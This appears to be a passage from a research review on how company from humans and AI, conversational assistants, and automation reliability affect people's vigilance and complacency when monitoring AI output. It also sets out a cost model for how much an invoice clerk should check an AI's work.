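In a review of virtual observers that Kim and colleagues cite, only one of 13 experiments, Park and Catrambone's, showed the full pattern. Eight of the 13 showed at least part of it. On average, virtual company improved performance on easy tasks by 0.18 standard deviations (Hedges' g), with a confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.64.

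An improvement of 0.18 would put the average person with virtual company ahead of about 57% of people working alone. The figure is 39% at the bottom of the interval, which would mean that virtual company does harm, and 74% at the top. Bond and Titus's range for human company, 54% to 64%, falls within that interval. The review's results are therefore consistent with virtual company being better than human company, about the same, useless or harmful, so they are not evidence that virtual observers have no effect.

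Four of the reports also did not make clear whether the experimenter stayed in the room, so a real person might have caused an effect that the researchers attributed to a virtual one.

Sutskova, Senju and Smith (2022), in *Impact of Video-Mediated Online Social Presence and Observance on Cognitive Performance*, avoided this problem by testing people in their own homes over Zoom. They analysed data from 54 people, who had up to 3.5 seconds for each puzzle. In an easy puzzle, people judged whether two pictures matched a third in shape or texture. In a difficult one, they judged whether two pairs of pictures changed in the same way.

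A third of the participants saw live video of the researcher. Another third saw a cartoon character and believed the researcher controlled it. The rest saw the same character and believed it was an AI, although the researcher controlled it in both cases. Everyone did some puzzles alone, some with the companion turned away, and some while the companion watched and marked their answers.

Company raised accuracy on difficult puzzles from 77.6% to 82.0% and sped up responses by about a tenth of a second. It had no effect on easy puzzles. Neither the improvement on difficult puzzles nor the lack of effect on easy ones fits Zajonc's theory. The improvement did not differ significantly between types of companion.

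The paper also reports that people did best overall with the AI and worst with the live human. This ranking doesn't show that an AI is better company than a person, because the overall scores include the puzzles that people solved alone. With only 18 people in each group, the AI group may just have contained more people who were good at puzzles. Sutskova and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people who expected a human to evaluate them later were under more stress throughout.

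Company improved performance on a video call, but a humanlike figure in a headset worsened it on the same kinds of puzzle. In a later paper, Sutskova and colleagues propose that a video call provides a "soft" social presence, which is less threatening than sharing a room. Company did not have to be human to have an effect in either setting. But each video-call condition lasted only about four minutes, and most of the vigilance decrement comes after that.

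### Working next to an AI

Many people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) use "body doubling" to help them start a task and stick to it. They work next to someone else, who may be doing something unrelated. Ara, Bin Rahim and colleagues (2025) note in *You Are Not Alone* that earlier controlled experiments found no significant benefit, even when people said the company motivated them.

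Their own experiment did find that people worked faster in company than alone. Twelve adults with ADHD built patterned brick walls in virtual reality for 20 minutes at a time. Each person worked once alone, once beside a human they had just met, and once beside "Remy", whom the experimenters introduced as an AI, in an order that varied from person to person. Participants laid 8.49 correct bricks a minute alone, 10.82 beside the human and 11.06 beside Remy. Both improvements over working alone were significant (p = .040 for the human and .030 for Remy, where p is the probability of a difference at least that large if company had no effect). The difference between the human and Remy was negligible.

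Remy was really one of the researchers. The experiment therefore shows that the effect still occurs when people believe their companion is an AI, but it does not show that an actual AI can produce it. This difference may matter little in practice, because the researcher followed a script that a program could also follow. The script included counting to eight before laying each brick, standing idle for ten seconds early on, and making a deliberate mistake after five minutes.

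A bigger difficulty is that the companions came with other features, any of which might have encouraged people to work faster. Participants could see their companion's progress bar next to their own, and a second camera feed of the companion at work. Remy also displayed remarks to itself, such as "I gotta speed up...". A moving progress bar without a companion might have had the same effect. In the terms used earlier, both companions were coactors, and they gave participants someone to compare themselves with.

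Laying bricks quickly is also a different task from noticing that something is wrong. If the invoice clerk approved 30% more invoices an hour beside an AI, the office would not know whether the clerk was reading them more carefully. The participants' own impressions would not answer that question either. When Ara and colleagues asked them how quickly they had worked, their ratings did not differ significantly between working alone and in company, although their actual speed did.

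In *Two's a Crowd*, Pimenova, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) studied a real AI as a companion. They interviewed 14 software developers with ADHD, nearly all of whom used AI coding tools at work. Many valued human company but worried about what colleagues would think of them. One liked the idea of body doubling but hesitated to ask teammates because he did not want them to watch him work. With an AI, developers could keep their momentum without feeling judged or watched. One said he felt better about programming with an AI than with a human, partly because the AI did not interrupt him with small talk.

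The interviews did not measure anyone's performance, so they can't show whether the developers caught more errors with an AI for company. The developers did say they remained responsible for errors. One refused to let AI write code for critical systems because a failure would be "all on me". Others still wanted a human to check their work when the stakes were high or when they could not tell whether the code was right.

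The developers liked AI company because it did not judge them, but human company seems to improve vigilance because people feel judged. An AI that nobody feels judged by may be pleasant to work with and still do nothing to prevent misses. Its company could still be worthwhile for people who find observation so stressful that they avoid working with others at all, but probably not for a reviewer whose attention is drifting.

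### Whether it matters that an AI is watching

Sutskova and colleagues also tested whether people perform differently when a companion watches them work. The table shows how performance changed when people believed they were being watched. In the 2025 experiment, people shared their screens with a researcher who appeared as a cartoon character.

| Experiment | Supposed watcher | Change when watched |
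|---|---|---|
| Video call, 2022 | Human on live video | Accuracy on difficult puzzles rose from 72.5% to 78.6% (p = .06) |
| Video call, 2022 | Human behind a cartoon | Easy puzzles 125 milliseconds faster (p = .016), with accuracy down from 94.6% to 90.6% (p = .073) |
| Video call, 2022 | AI | No significant change |
| Virtual reality, 2023 | Human | 54 milliseconds slower (p < .001), with accuracy down from 92.5% to 91.0% (p = .021) |
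| Virtual reality, 2023 | AI | 32 milliseconds slower (p = .040), with no significant change in accuracy |
| Video call, 2025 | Human behind a cartoon | Easy puzzles 49 milliseconds faster (p = .040) |

Sutskova and Ford (2026), in *Social Facilitation of Creative Reflection*, say that only observation by a real human changed performance in the 2022 experiment, and that this could mean human presence is essential for changing behaviour. The 2022 results are weaker than this summary suggests. The main test, of whether the effect of being watched depended on the watcher and the difficulty of the puzzle, was not significant (p = .68 for accuracy and .43 for speed). The original paper therefore says it can draw no firm conclusion.

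The remaining evidence is twelve smaller comparisons, one for each combination of watcher, difficulty and measure. Only one was significant, and it involved the cartoon rather than the live human. If being watched had no effect, twelve independent comparisons would still produce at least one significant result about 46% of the time.

The summary is defensible if "real human" includes a person who appears as a cartoon, since the only hints of a change came from the two groups who thought a person was watching. But as with Klinger's buzzers, the difference between the groups was not itself significant, so these hints do not show that a human watcher has more effect than an AI.

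The 2023 experiment provides stronger evidence of a difference between human and AI watchers, but it also contradicts the idea that only humans matter. People were slower and less accurate when a supposed human watched them, and a supposed AI watcher slowed them by a little over half as much. The planned test of whether the two watchers had different effects was again not significant. The most reasonable reading of both experiments is that people do respond to an AI watcher, but less than to a human one.

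All three experiments were small for detecting an effect of company. Sutskova and colleagues chose their sample sizes based on an earlier study in which the effect they were looking for accounted for about 16% of the relevant variation. Bond and Titus put the typical effect of human company at 3% at most. The two percentages are calculated slightly differently, but experiments that can reliably detect only large effects will miss most small ones and tend to exaggerate the few they detect.

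The 2022 experiment may also be out of date. Its participants imagined an in-house algorithm that marked answers right or wrong. Sutskova and Ford point out that people now see AI systems as more independent and trust them for advice on personal matters. They propose testing whether a more capable AI gives people a stronger sense of being evaluated. It might well, because an AI that can explain what a clerk overlooked on an invoice is a more credible judge than a program that records a key press.

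None of the watchers in the table reliably made people more accurate. In two separate experiments, people on video calls got faster at easy puzzles when they thought they were being watched. Sutskova, Senju and Smith (2025), in *Deconstructing Mere Presence and Audience Effect During Videoconferencing*, suggest that people speed up because that is the easiest way to look competent. That would be unwelcome in oversight, where a reviewer who wants to look competent should read more carefully.

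### Being seen without seeing anyone

The 2025 experiment by Sutskova and colleagues, who collected the data in 2021 and 2022, separated three things that usually happen together on a video call. Each of 27 people solved puzzles under all eight combinations of their own camera on or off, their screen shared or not, and the researcher's cartoon character visible or hidden. Everyone knew that a human controlled the character.

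People got 85.1% of puzzles right when their own cameras were on and the companion could see them, compared with 82.9% when their cameras were off (p = .038). Most of the gain came on difficult puzzles. Seeing the companion made no difference to speed or accuracy. Sharing the screen had no significant effect overall, though it made people faster on easy puzzles, as the table shows.

If this result holds up, the effect depends on whether someone can see the worker, and giving an AI a face for the worker to look at is pointless. But people whose cameras were on could also see themselves, and Sutskova and colleagues cite earlier work in which people performed better on video calls when their own image was visible. Seeing themselves might therefore have had as much effect as being watched. The experiment also had no AI companion, so it can't show whether being visible to an AI has the same effect.

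Even so, the arrangement resembles the software already commonly used at work to record employees' decisions, speed and errors. Such software has no body or visible gaze, but it can still be an evaluative presence if employees believe that someone will use the record to judge them. Sutskova and colleagues cite 1995 research on such software by Aiello and Kolb, which found that people's performance changed once they learned that another person was monitoring it, even without seeing the observer or knowing who it was.

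The participants in the 2023 experiment who were alone except for a fan were in a similar position, because they believed that something they couldn't see might be monitoring them. When they saw on the screen that monitoring had started, those who expected a human slowed down by 60 to 77 milliseconds, depending on the difficulty of the puzzle. Those who expected an AI slowed down by less than 20. Each group had only 17 or 18 people, so the difference is merely suggestive, but it is in the same direction as the experiment's other results.

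The watcher's conclusions didn't matter to participants in any of these experiments. In 2022 they believed that the marks would help researchers check software, and nobody's pay or reputation depended on them. Sutskova and Ford mention an older theory that AI companions may never affect people as much as human ones do, because AI companions have no real influence over people's lives. An AI that scores the clerk's decisions and sends the scores to a manager does have such influence, and the clerk would have good reason to care what the manager reads even if they didn't care about the AI's judgment itself.

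Monitoring software of this kind should therefore affect a reviewer more than a robot on the desk or a face on the screen would. Whether the effect is good depends on what the software can measure. If it logs only speed and queries, a reviewer who wants a good score will probably work faster and raise fewer queries.

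## AI systems that talk to the person on watch

The companions described so far hardly spoke. Many AI systems can hold a conversation, which might keep a bored person alert when silent company would not. Conversation might also distract the person from the watch, as Klinger suspected had happened to the paired trainees at Fort Bliss.

Most of the evidence comes from driving, because automation turns drivers into monitors. In a partially automated car, the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road for anything the system cannot handle. In a conditionally automated car, the driver may look away but must take over when the car gives a signal.

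### Passive fatigue

Passive fatigue is the tiredness and loss of motivation that come from having too little to do for a long time. In one experiment, about half the drivers were moderately to highly fatigued after 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving. When people drove manually, it took 40 to 50 minutes for about half to become that fatigued.

A question might relieve this fatigue, as underload theories predict, because the driver has to listen, think and reply. But thinking about the reply uses attention that the watch may need. Whether conversation is worthwhile therefore depends on how drowsy the person is and how much of the watch is spent talking.

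### Simulator studies

In *Stimulating Conversation*, Large, Burnett and colleagues had about 20 people follow another car along a dull simulated motorway for two half-hour drives. On one drive, "Vid" talked to them. The researchers introduced Vid as a prototype digital assistant, but he was an actor in another room, speaking with a slight computer-like inflection. He offered to set reminders or find a way around congestion, and each remark called for an answer. The car was not automated, so these drivers had more to do than someone who only monitors a system.

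Drivers felt less sleepy after the drive with Vid, rating themselves 2.9 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.9 after driving alone. They also kept their lane better. Their pupils were larger, which suggests higher arousal, but their heart rate and blinking did not change.

The most striking result came from a pedestrian who walked out from behind a parked car. On average, drivers with Vid lifted their foot from the accelerator 559 feet before the hazard, while those driving alone did so only after passing it. But the pedestrian appeared only on each person's second drive, so this compares two groups of roughly ten people, and the paper reports no significance test for it. The researchers also faked a lost signal shortly beforehand so that nobody would be talking to Vid at the time. The result therefore shows how alert drivers were after a conversation, but not how well they would have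 noticed the pedestrian during one.

In *Exploring the benefits of conversing with a digital voice assistant* (Mahajan, Large and colleagues, 2021), 24 people each took two trips, one with an assistant and one without, in a car that drove itself for about 25 minutes and then told them to take over. The assistant played recorded messages, mostly about the road and traffic, and started a new exchange at least every three minutes. Most exchanges lasted 30 to 60 seconds.

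Six drivers nodded off without the assistant, and none did with it. Drivers rated their sleepiness just before the takeover at 5.5 on a nine-point scale with the assistant and 6.8 without it, though they gave these ratings from memory after the drive. Drivers with the assistant again had larger pupils. In the minute around the takeover, they glanced at the road ahead about 18 times, compared with 14 for drivers without it.

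The researchers estimated that drivers were ready to take control 39% faster with the assistant. Drivers counted as ready when they had their hands on the wheel, feet on the pedals and eyes on the road. The estimate was 31% in an earlier conference version of the paper. The exact size of the gain is doubtful because the statistical model has ten explanatory variables, which is a lot for 24 people.

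It is also unclear how much of the gain came from alertness. The assistant stopped talking a minute before the takeover, but by then it had told drivers about a pedestrian crossing and a new speed limit ahead. Drivers without the assistant did not get these warnings. They may have been slower because they were drowsy, or because they knew less about what was coming.

It is also uncertain whether the person has to talk back. In a companion paper, *Exploring the effectiveness of a digital voice assistant to maintain driver alertness*, the same team found that talkative and quiet drivers were equally alert, although the talkative ones took hold of the wheel sooner. But the drivers chose how much to talk, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. A later study compared five ways of using a voice assistant on simulated late-night drives, from ignoring it to answering questions. According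 to *New study shows in-car voice assistants could help prevent drowsy driving crashes* (2025), a summary by the European road safety organisation ETSC, repeating phrases and answering questions kept drivers more alert than listening did.

### A live agent on a test track

These assistants were an actor and a set of recordings. Cockram, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a real AI assistant, "Zoe", in *Small Talk, Big Impact*, a paper for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction. Zoe ran on one of OpenAI's GPT-4 models and spoke to people in a conditionally automated car on a closed rural track, with a safety driver beside them.

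Forty people watched videos for 35 minutes while the car drove, then sat through seven identical laps with nothing to do. On the second-to-last lap, Zoe talked to 25 of them for two minutes, asking what they could see and whether they had noticed any wildlife. The other 15, the control group, heard nothing.

People rated their own sleepiness on the nine-point scale before and after that lap. Ratings fell from 4.5 to 3.4 in the group that talked to Zoe and rose from 4.1 to 4.7 in the control group, and the two trends differed significantly (p = .006). On video, drivers fidgeted less and looked around more during and after the conversation, though some still yawned and blinked slowly.

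The study did not establish that Zoe made anyone a safer monitor. Every driver had to take over on the last lap, but the paper does not report how well they did it. The control group had no interruption, so the benefit may have had little to do with Zoe's conversation, and two minutes of radio might have worked too.

In interviews, nearly everyone said Zoe was useful for waking drivers up, including people in the control group, who encountered it only after the drive. They disagreed about whether they would want it in their own cars. One driver found the conversation "alerting" but "really boring", and several worried about distraction. A member of the control group pointed out that asking drivers what they could see might make them take their eyes off the road.

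### Questions about the road

Both Zoe and Mahajan's assistant talked mainly about the surroundings. Xiaolu Bai and Jing Feng of North Carolina State University tested whether the topic matters. NC State's *How Simple Prompts Can Make Partially Automated Cars Safer* describes their two simulator experiments, published in 2025, each with 24 people. A beep announced a written question, either about the road ("Is the speed limit still 55 miles per hour?") or about daily life, such as whether the driver had eaten breakfast. Some drives had no questions.

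In the first experiment, drivers were free to do other things. They took over fastest when they had been answering questions about the road. Questions about daily life helped less, but were still better than none.

This ranking makes sense because a driver has to be awake and know what is happening on the road. A question about breakfast only helps the driver stay awake. To say whether the speed limit has changed, the driver has to look for a sign or remember the last one. Answering therefore directs the extra alertness to the road and gives the driver information that will be useful in a takeover.

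In the second experiment, drivers could earn money by solving anagrams on their phones. They took over less well in every condition, and neither kind of question made much difference.

Mishler and Chen, in *Boring but Demanding*, found nearly the opposite of the first experiment. They had 117 students watch a 45-minute video of a drive in a partially automated car and respond whenever an oncoming vehicle crossed the centre line. One group answered general-knowledge questions during the video, another answered questions about the road, and a control group answered none. There were only eight questions, and they were very easy, such as "Is January the first month of the year?" (Rice University, *New Rice U. research finds verbal prompts can make semi-automated driving safer*).

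Detection fell and responses slowed over the session, but the decline was smaller in the group with general-knowledge questions. Questions about the road did not reduce the decline. Overload theories can explain the difference, because people had to search the scene to answer questions about the road, and this took the same visual attention they needed to spot dangerous vehicles. They could answer general-knowledge questions without searching the scene.

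There is a possible explanation for the difference between the two results, though nobody has tested it directly. Bai and Feng's drivers had other things to look at, so a question about the road could bring their attention back to it. Mishler and Chen's students were already watching the road, so a question about one part of it could only draw their attention away from the oncoming lane. If this is right, a question about the scene helps someone who has stopped looking but may hinder someone already looking in the right place. Mishler and Chen's experiment was larger and is much closer to a classic watch, because their students had to notice hazards that nobody announced.

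### What a conversation costs

Monk, Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent*, measured how much attention a conversation takes from a driver while it is going on. The researchers work for the consulting firm Exponent and for Google, which makes Gemini Live, the voice assistant they tested. They recruited 32 people to drive an ordinary car on public roads in Maryland. Every three to five seconds a device on the driver's collarbone vibrated, and the driver had to press a switch on one finger. People miss more of these vibrations when a task takes more of their attention.

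| What the driver was doing besides driving | Vibrations missed |
|---|---|
| Following directions on a screen | 29% |
| Talking with Gemini Live at some length | 43% |
| Talking on a hands-free phone | 43% |
| Asking Gemini Live a single question | 45% |
| Doing sums while memorising words | 52% |

Drivers talking to the assistant missed about 50% more vibrations than drivers who were only following directions. The effect did not grow during conversations of up to six minutes. But drivers hardly noticed it, and the typical driver gave the assistant the lowest possible rating for mental effort.

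Monk and colleagues consider this impairment acceptable because a hands-free call causes the same amount, and large studies of everyday driving have not linked such calls to more crashes. They suggest that drivers compensate by slowing down, leaving more space or pausing the conversation when the road gets difficult. Someone watching an AI work at a pace they can't control has fewer ways to compensate.

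These results are compatible with the simulator studies, which measured drowsy people mostly after a conversation had ended. Monk and colleagues measured people during a conversation, when they were probably alert anyway. A real watch would include both the benefit afterwards and the loss during the conversation. Suppose that conversation takes up a quarter of the watch, roughly as in Mahajan's study, and lowers detection by 14 percentage points while it lasts. To make up for that, detection would have to rise by about 5 points during the other three-quarters (14 × ¼ ÷ ¾ ≈ 4.7). If each of Mishler and Chen's eight questions took 15 seconds, the required gain would be only about 0.7 points. This calculation is crude, since missing a frequent vibration is different from missing a rare hazard, but it shows why a few short questions are less likely to reduce detection overall than an AI that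 talks for much of the watch.

Mishler and Chen's review of earlier experiments also found that the extra tasks that helped people on watch were mostly brief and occasional, and did not overlap with the watch. The harmful ones tended to be continuous and to tax memory. The subject of a conversation can also do harm. Mahajan and colleagues describe an experiment in which drivers had 30-second phone conversations about traffic collisions, which upset them and made them drive worse after taking over.

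### From the car to the desk

The preference for short, occasional questions probably carries over to desk work. Other findings may not, because a driver's watch is mainly visual and uses little language. A clerk reading invoices or a programmer reading code is already processing language, so a talking assistant is likely to interfere more. In experiments that Mishler and Chen cite, people watching a screen for a rare letter lost vigilance faster if they also had to hold words or positions in memory.

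The invoice clerk may also have less passive fatigue to relieve, since every invoice requires a decision. People who wait while an AI agent works through a long task are more like the drivers, and a question about what the agent has just done might bring their attention back to its work. But people who fill the wait with other demanding work are more like Bai and Feng's anagram solvers, on whom questions had almost no effect.

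Reviewers might gain more from a small action that is part of the monitoring itself. Mishler and Chen mention an air traffic control experiment in which people had to click on each aircraft as it entered the airspace, and this eliminated the vigilance decrement. The clerk might similarly click on the total of the original invoice before approving each entry. Unlike a question about one detail, this action applies to every entry, so it doesn't depend on the AI to select where the clerk should look. An AI that could identify the wrong entry could correct it. If it can't, its questions may direct the clerk to the parts of the invoice it has read correctly.

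None of these studies measured whether a talking AI changes how many errors people miss in documents or code. Most of the driving studies that measured performance looked at how people responded after the car signalled them to take over, but a reviewer gets no such signal when an invoice is wrong. All of them were also short. Large and colleagues suspected that Vid may have raised arousal partly because it was new, but a clerk would hear the same assistant every working day.

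## How a reliable AI draws attention away from its own errors

An AI coworker can also do the work while a person supervises it. Aircraft crews have worked this way for decades. In December 1972 an airliner crashed near Miami after its crew became absorbed in a landing-gear light and failed to notice that the autopilot was no longer holding their altitude. NASA's reporting system for aviation incidents has a category for "complacency", which it defines as self-satisfaction that may reduce vigilance because someone wrongly assumes all is well.

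The definition describes an attitude, but the crew at Miami were busy rather than smug. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes an analysis of 143 incidents reported to NASA between 1986 and 1992. Pilots who failed to monitor something had most often been distracted by another task.

### The flight simulator experiments

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments that tested 40 people in total on a simple flight simulator. An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), gives more detail on the main experiment, which tested 24 people.

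Each person did three jobs at once on a single screen. They used a joystick to keep a target centred, switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level, and watched four gauges for faults. Software helped only with the gauges. When it detected a fault, a red light came on and the software fixed the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the gauge's pointer wandering and press a key. If they didn't, the fault cleared by itself, apparently with no sign that the person had missed it.

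Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. For some people the software always caught 14 of them (87.5% reliability), and for others it always caught nine (56.25%). For the rest it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The experimenters told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but warned them that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to catch the faults it missed.

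In the first ten minutes, people whose software had constant reliability and people whose software had alternating reliability did not differ significantly in how many of its failures they caught. After that, the alternating group caught significantly more. Their detection rate passed 80% after 40 minutes, while the constant group's rate stayed low. The researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes of the two-hour experiment. The constant group then caught more faults than before, but still fewer than the alternating group.

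The number of failures does not explain the difference. Before the shutdown, people with constant reliability had either 20 or 70 failures to catch, an average of 45, and everyone with alternating reliability had 45. People with alternating reliability also did not do significantly worse at their other tasks, the joystick and the fuel, though an experiment this small could have missed a modest difference.

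More surprisingly, people whose software always caught 14 faults did about as well as those whose software always caught nine. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that consistency mattered but the level of reliability did not, at least within this range. Groups of about six people are weak support for that conclusion.

In the 1993 paper's other test, people had only the gauges to monitor. They detected the software's failures very efficiently, whether its reliability was constant or alternating, so the failures could be noticed. In the main experiment, people had to look away from the joystick and fuel tasks to check the gauges, and they neglected the gauges because the software usually handled them. Reliable software seems to cause many misses only when people have other tasks.

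However, people can still miss errors when they have nothing else to do. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996) found that people watching only a simple display were also less likely to notice a lone failure late in a session. But the invoice clerk would probably catch more errors if they only had to check entries than if they also had to answer calls from suppliers, because calls need an immediate response, while an unchecked entry causes no trouble until someone discovers the wrong payment.

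### Complacency as a way of dividing attention

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) treats complacency as a way of allocating attention. By its definition, a person is complacent when they monitor an automated system less than some standard requires and perform worse as a result, for example by missing a failure or noticing it late. Complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Experts are susceptible too, and simple practice does not eliminate it.

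In their account, a person who sees a system work well starts to check it less. Checking less usually has no bad consequences, because the system is usually right, so the person checks even less. An error can break this cycle, but only if the person finds out about it.

Suppose an AI gets 5% of invoices wrong, and a clerk catches 80% of the errors in the invoices they check. The clerk will find errors in 4% of all invoices when checking every one, but in only 2% when checking half. A clerk who forgets about the unchecked half may think the AI has improved and see that as a good reason to check even less.

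People can become complacent without being lazy or arrogant. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer model, built from simple connected units, that reproduces both the basic complacency effect and the benefit of varying the automation's reliability.

Evidence that people look less at systems they trust is fairly good, though not uniform. Avril, Cegarra and colleagues had people do three tasks, one of them automated, for 90 minutes. People looked at the automation less and less when it was perfectly reliable, and more and more when it never worked. The more they trusted it, the less they looked at it. An earlier experiment by Avril, Valéry and Navarro, with 96 people, tested automation at 0% and 100% reliability as well as the two levels from the 1993 study. People spent the least time looking at the monitoring task when automation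 that supplied information was most reliable. But the reliability of automation that took action affected neither where they looked nor how well they did.

*Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996), an influential study of trust and intervention in a simulated process plant, has also failed to replicate. Lee and colleagues repeated the work in 2021 with a simulated pasteurising plant and found patterns inconsistent with the original results. This doesn't undermine the 1993 experiments, which measured detection rather than trust, but it is a reason not to treat people's reported trust as a measure of how well they monitor.

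Questionnaires about complacency have a similar problem. Gawron describes a 2001 experiment in which 40 students monitored an automated system while controlling a joystick and managing fuel. Those who scored high on a scale of "complacency potential" did worse at monitoring, as expected, but also did worse with the joystick. If they had moved their attention from the automated task to the manual ones, they should have done better with the joystick. High scorers also reported more boredom and more everyday lapses of attention, so the scale may partly identify people who are generally inattentive.

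### When checking less is the right decision

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the idea of complacency in 2000. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they argue that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect a signal. A person with several things to watch can't look at them all at once, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. People may be right to look less often at a reliable system.

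Whether it is sensible depends on costs. Checking an item is worthwhile when:

error rate × chance of catching the error × cost of a miss > cost of a check

Suppose checking an entry costs $1, perhaps for a minute of the clerk's time, and a wrong payment costs $50. The clerk catches 80% of errors in the entries they check. If the AI gets 5% of invoices wrong, the average check saves 0.05 × 0.8 × $50 = $2, twice what it costs. If the AI gets 2% wrong, the average check saves only $0.80, and the clerk would do better not to check. The break-even error rate is 2.5%.

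The table shows the results for a week of 2,000 invoices.

| AI error rate | What the clerk does | Cost of checking | Wrong payments | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Checks everything | 2,000 | 20 | 3,000 |
| 5% | Checks nothing | 0 | 100 | 5,000 |
| 2% | Checks everything | 2,000 | 8 | 2,400 |
| 2% | Checks nothing | 0 | 40 | 2,000 |

When the AI's error rate falls from 5% to 2%, a clerk who minimises total cost stops checking, and wrong payments double from 20 to 40. The office is still better off, because it saves more on checking than it loses to the extra wrong payments. So a rise in missed errors after an AI improves does not prove that anyone has become careless.

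In practice, the clerk can glance at an entry or study it closely. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models how long a worker should spend checking AI drafts. It predicts that as the AI improves, a well-informed worker will spend less time checking, but the share of work sent out with errors will stay the same until the AI is good enough for the worker to stop checking.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Let q be the AI's error rate and M the cost of a miss, measured in minutes. Suppose that the chance of an error surviving t minutes of checking is exp(−t/τ), where a smaller τ means that errors are easier to find. The expected cost of each invoice is then:

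t + q × M × exp(−t/τ)

As long as checking is worthwhile at all, this cost is lowest when:

q × exp(−t/τ) = τ/M

The left side is the share of invoices that result in a wrong payment. The right side does not contain q, so a better AI doesn't reduce that share. If τ is half a minute and M is 50 minutes, the share is 1%, or 20 wrong payments a week. The clerk should spend about 48 seconds on each invoice when the AI gets 5% wrong and about 21 seconds when it gets 2% wrong. Both cases lead to 20 wrong payments a week. Below a 1% error rate, the clerk should stop checking. An organisation that wants fewer wrong payments would have to make errors easier to find or persuade the clerk to treat each missed error as more serious.

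*Counting the Bandages* also predicts that a worker who trusts an AI too much will be faster and less accurate. It cites an experiment in which consultants used an AI on an ordinary-looking task that the AI handled badly. They finished sooner than consultants without the AI and were wrong more often. The paper's own tests used AI reviewers, so they don't show whether human reviewers adjust their checking time in this way.

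A clerk who relies on the average error rate can misjudge which invoices to check. If the AI gets 11% of invoices from new suppliers wrong and 1% of the rest, and a tenth of all invoices come from new suppliers, the overall error rate is 2%, which is below the break-even point. But checking a new supplier's invoice saves 4.4 on average, more than four times what the check costs. A sensible clerk would check every invoice from a new supplier and skip the rest.

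Checking is also less useful if the reviewer has lost the skill to do it well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that overseeing an AI erodes the abilities that oversight requires. If the clerk's catch rate fell from 80% to 50%, the break-even error rate would rise from 2.5% to 4%, and checking an AI with a 3% error rate would no longer be worthwhile. The office could gradually lose its ability to find errors even if each decision to skip a check was reasonable.

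People can also check or intervene too much. Parasuraman and Riley call neglecting automation that would help "disuse", and say false alarms commonly cause it. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes research in which people working with a highly reliable AI often did worse than the AI would have done alone. The formula leaves out the harm done when a reviewer changes a correct entry to a wrong one. For a very accurate AI, that harm could outweigh the benefit of the errors the reviewer catches.

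### How to measure complacency

If it is sensible to check a reliable AI somewhat less, then complacency means checking it less than one should. Researchers can't identify complacency from missed errors alone. They would also need to know how much people checked and how much they should have checked.

In the invoice office, the researcher could plant errors, record how often people open the original invoice, and pay people according to the costs of checks and misses. The catch rate would be the share of planted errors that people caught after opening the original, and the researcher could use it in the formula to find the best policy. Suppose someone opened 60% of the originals. With a 5% error rate and the costs above, they should have opened them all, so they would have fallen short by 40 percentage points. With a 2% error rate, and no way to tell which entries were riskier, the same person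 would be checking too much.

The researcher should also ask people what they think the error rate is. Someone who wrongly believes it is 2% and checks nothing is making a reasonable decision based on bad information. Telling that person the true rate might solve the problem, but it would do little for someone who already knew the rate and still skipped the checks.

The 1993 experiments measured how many failures people caught, but not how often they looked or should have looked. People whose system had constant reliability may have been following instructions, since the experimenters had told them to concentrate on the other two tasks. The best evidence that they looked too rarely is that people whose system alternated in reliability had the same instructions and caught far more failures, with no measurable loss on those tasks.

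Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, calculated the best pattern of looking for a flight simulation of this kind and applied the model to earlier data. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, but they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient. They may have fallen short of the best pattern because they were still learning how to divide their attention.

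In that model, the best pattern of looking was the same however reliable the software was, which seems to conflict with the idea that people should look less at a more reliable system. This may be because even the better software in the 1993 experiments failed twice every ten minutes, often enough to make looking regularly worthwhile. Many AI systems now make far fewer errors, so people may well be right to check them less.

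Telling people that a system makes mistakes may help. In *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, Starke and Baber gave 36 people a financial fraud detection task, which is closer to the clerk's job than flying is. A decision aid highlighted the sources of information it rated as important. The researchers told some people that the aid was 100% reliable, told others that it was 90% or 80% reliable, and told the rest nothing about its reliability. Only the people who believed it was 100% reliable systematically followed its suggestions.

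A warning may become less effective with experience, though. In *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), a model of how people learn while using AI, people start from an assistant's stated error rate and revise their view of its reliability each time they find out whether its verdict was right. The model assumes that they always find out, but the clerk learns of errors mainly by catching them, and so is likely to come to trust the AI too much. *Looks Fine to Me* notes that researchers know relatively little about how the quality of oversight changes as people keep using an AI, especially when nothing signals a need for closer scrutiny.

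### What happens when people see the AI fail

Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted that software whose reliability alternated would keep people alert. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", in which people form a fixed view of something when they first meet it, and later similar encounters reinforce that view. Software that is always equally reliable gives them no reason to reconsider. Frequent failures alone don't seem to keep people alert, because people whose software missed seven faults in every ten minutes still did poorly.

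Making an AI less consistent on purpose would rarely be worthwhile. In the 1993 experiments, the alternating software caught about 72% of faults on average. If a person caught 80% of the rest, they would catch about 94% together. To match that with the software that always caught 87.5%, the person would have to catch 55% of the faults it missed, so inconsistency could improve the combined result if it made people much more alert. But an AI that is right 99% of the time does better unwatched than a person working with an AI that alternates between 90% and 99%. Even if the person caught 80% of that AI's failures, the pair would be right only 98.9% of the time.

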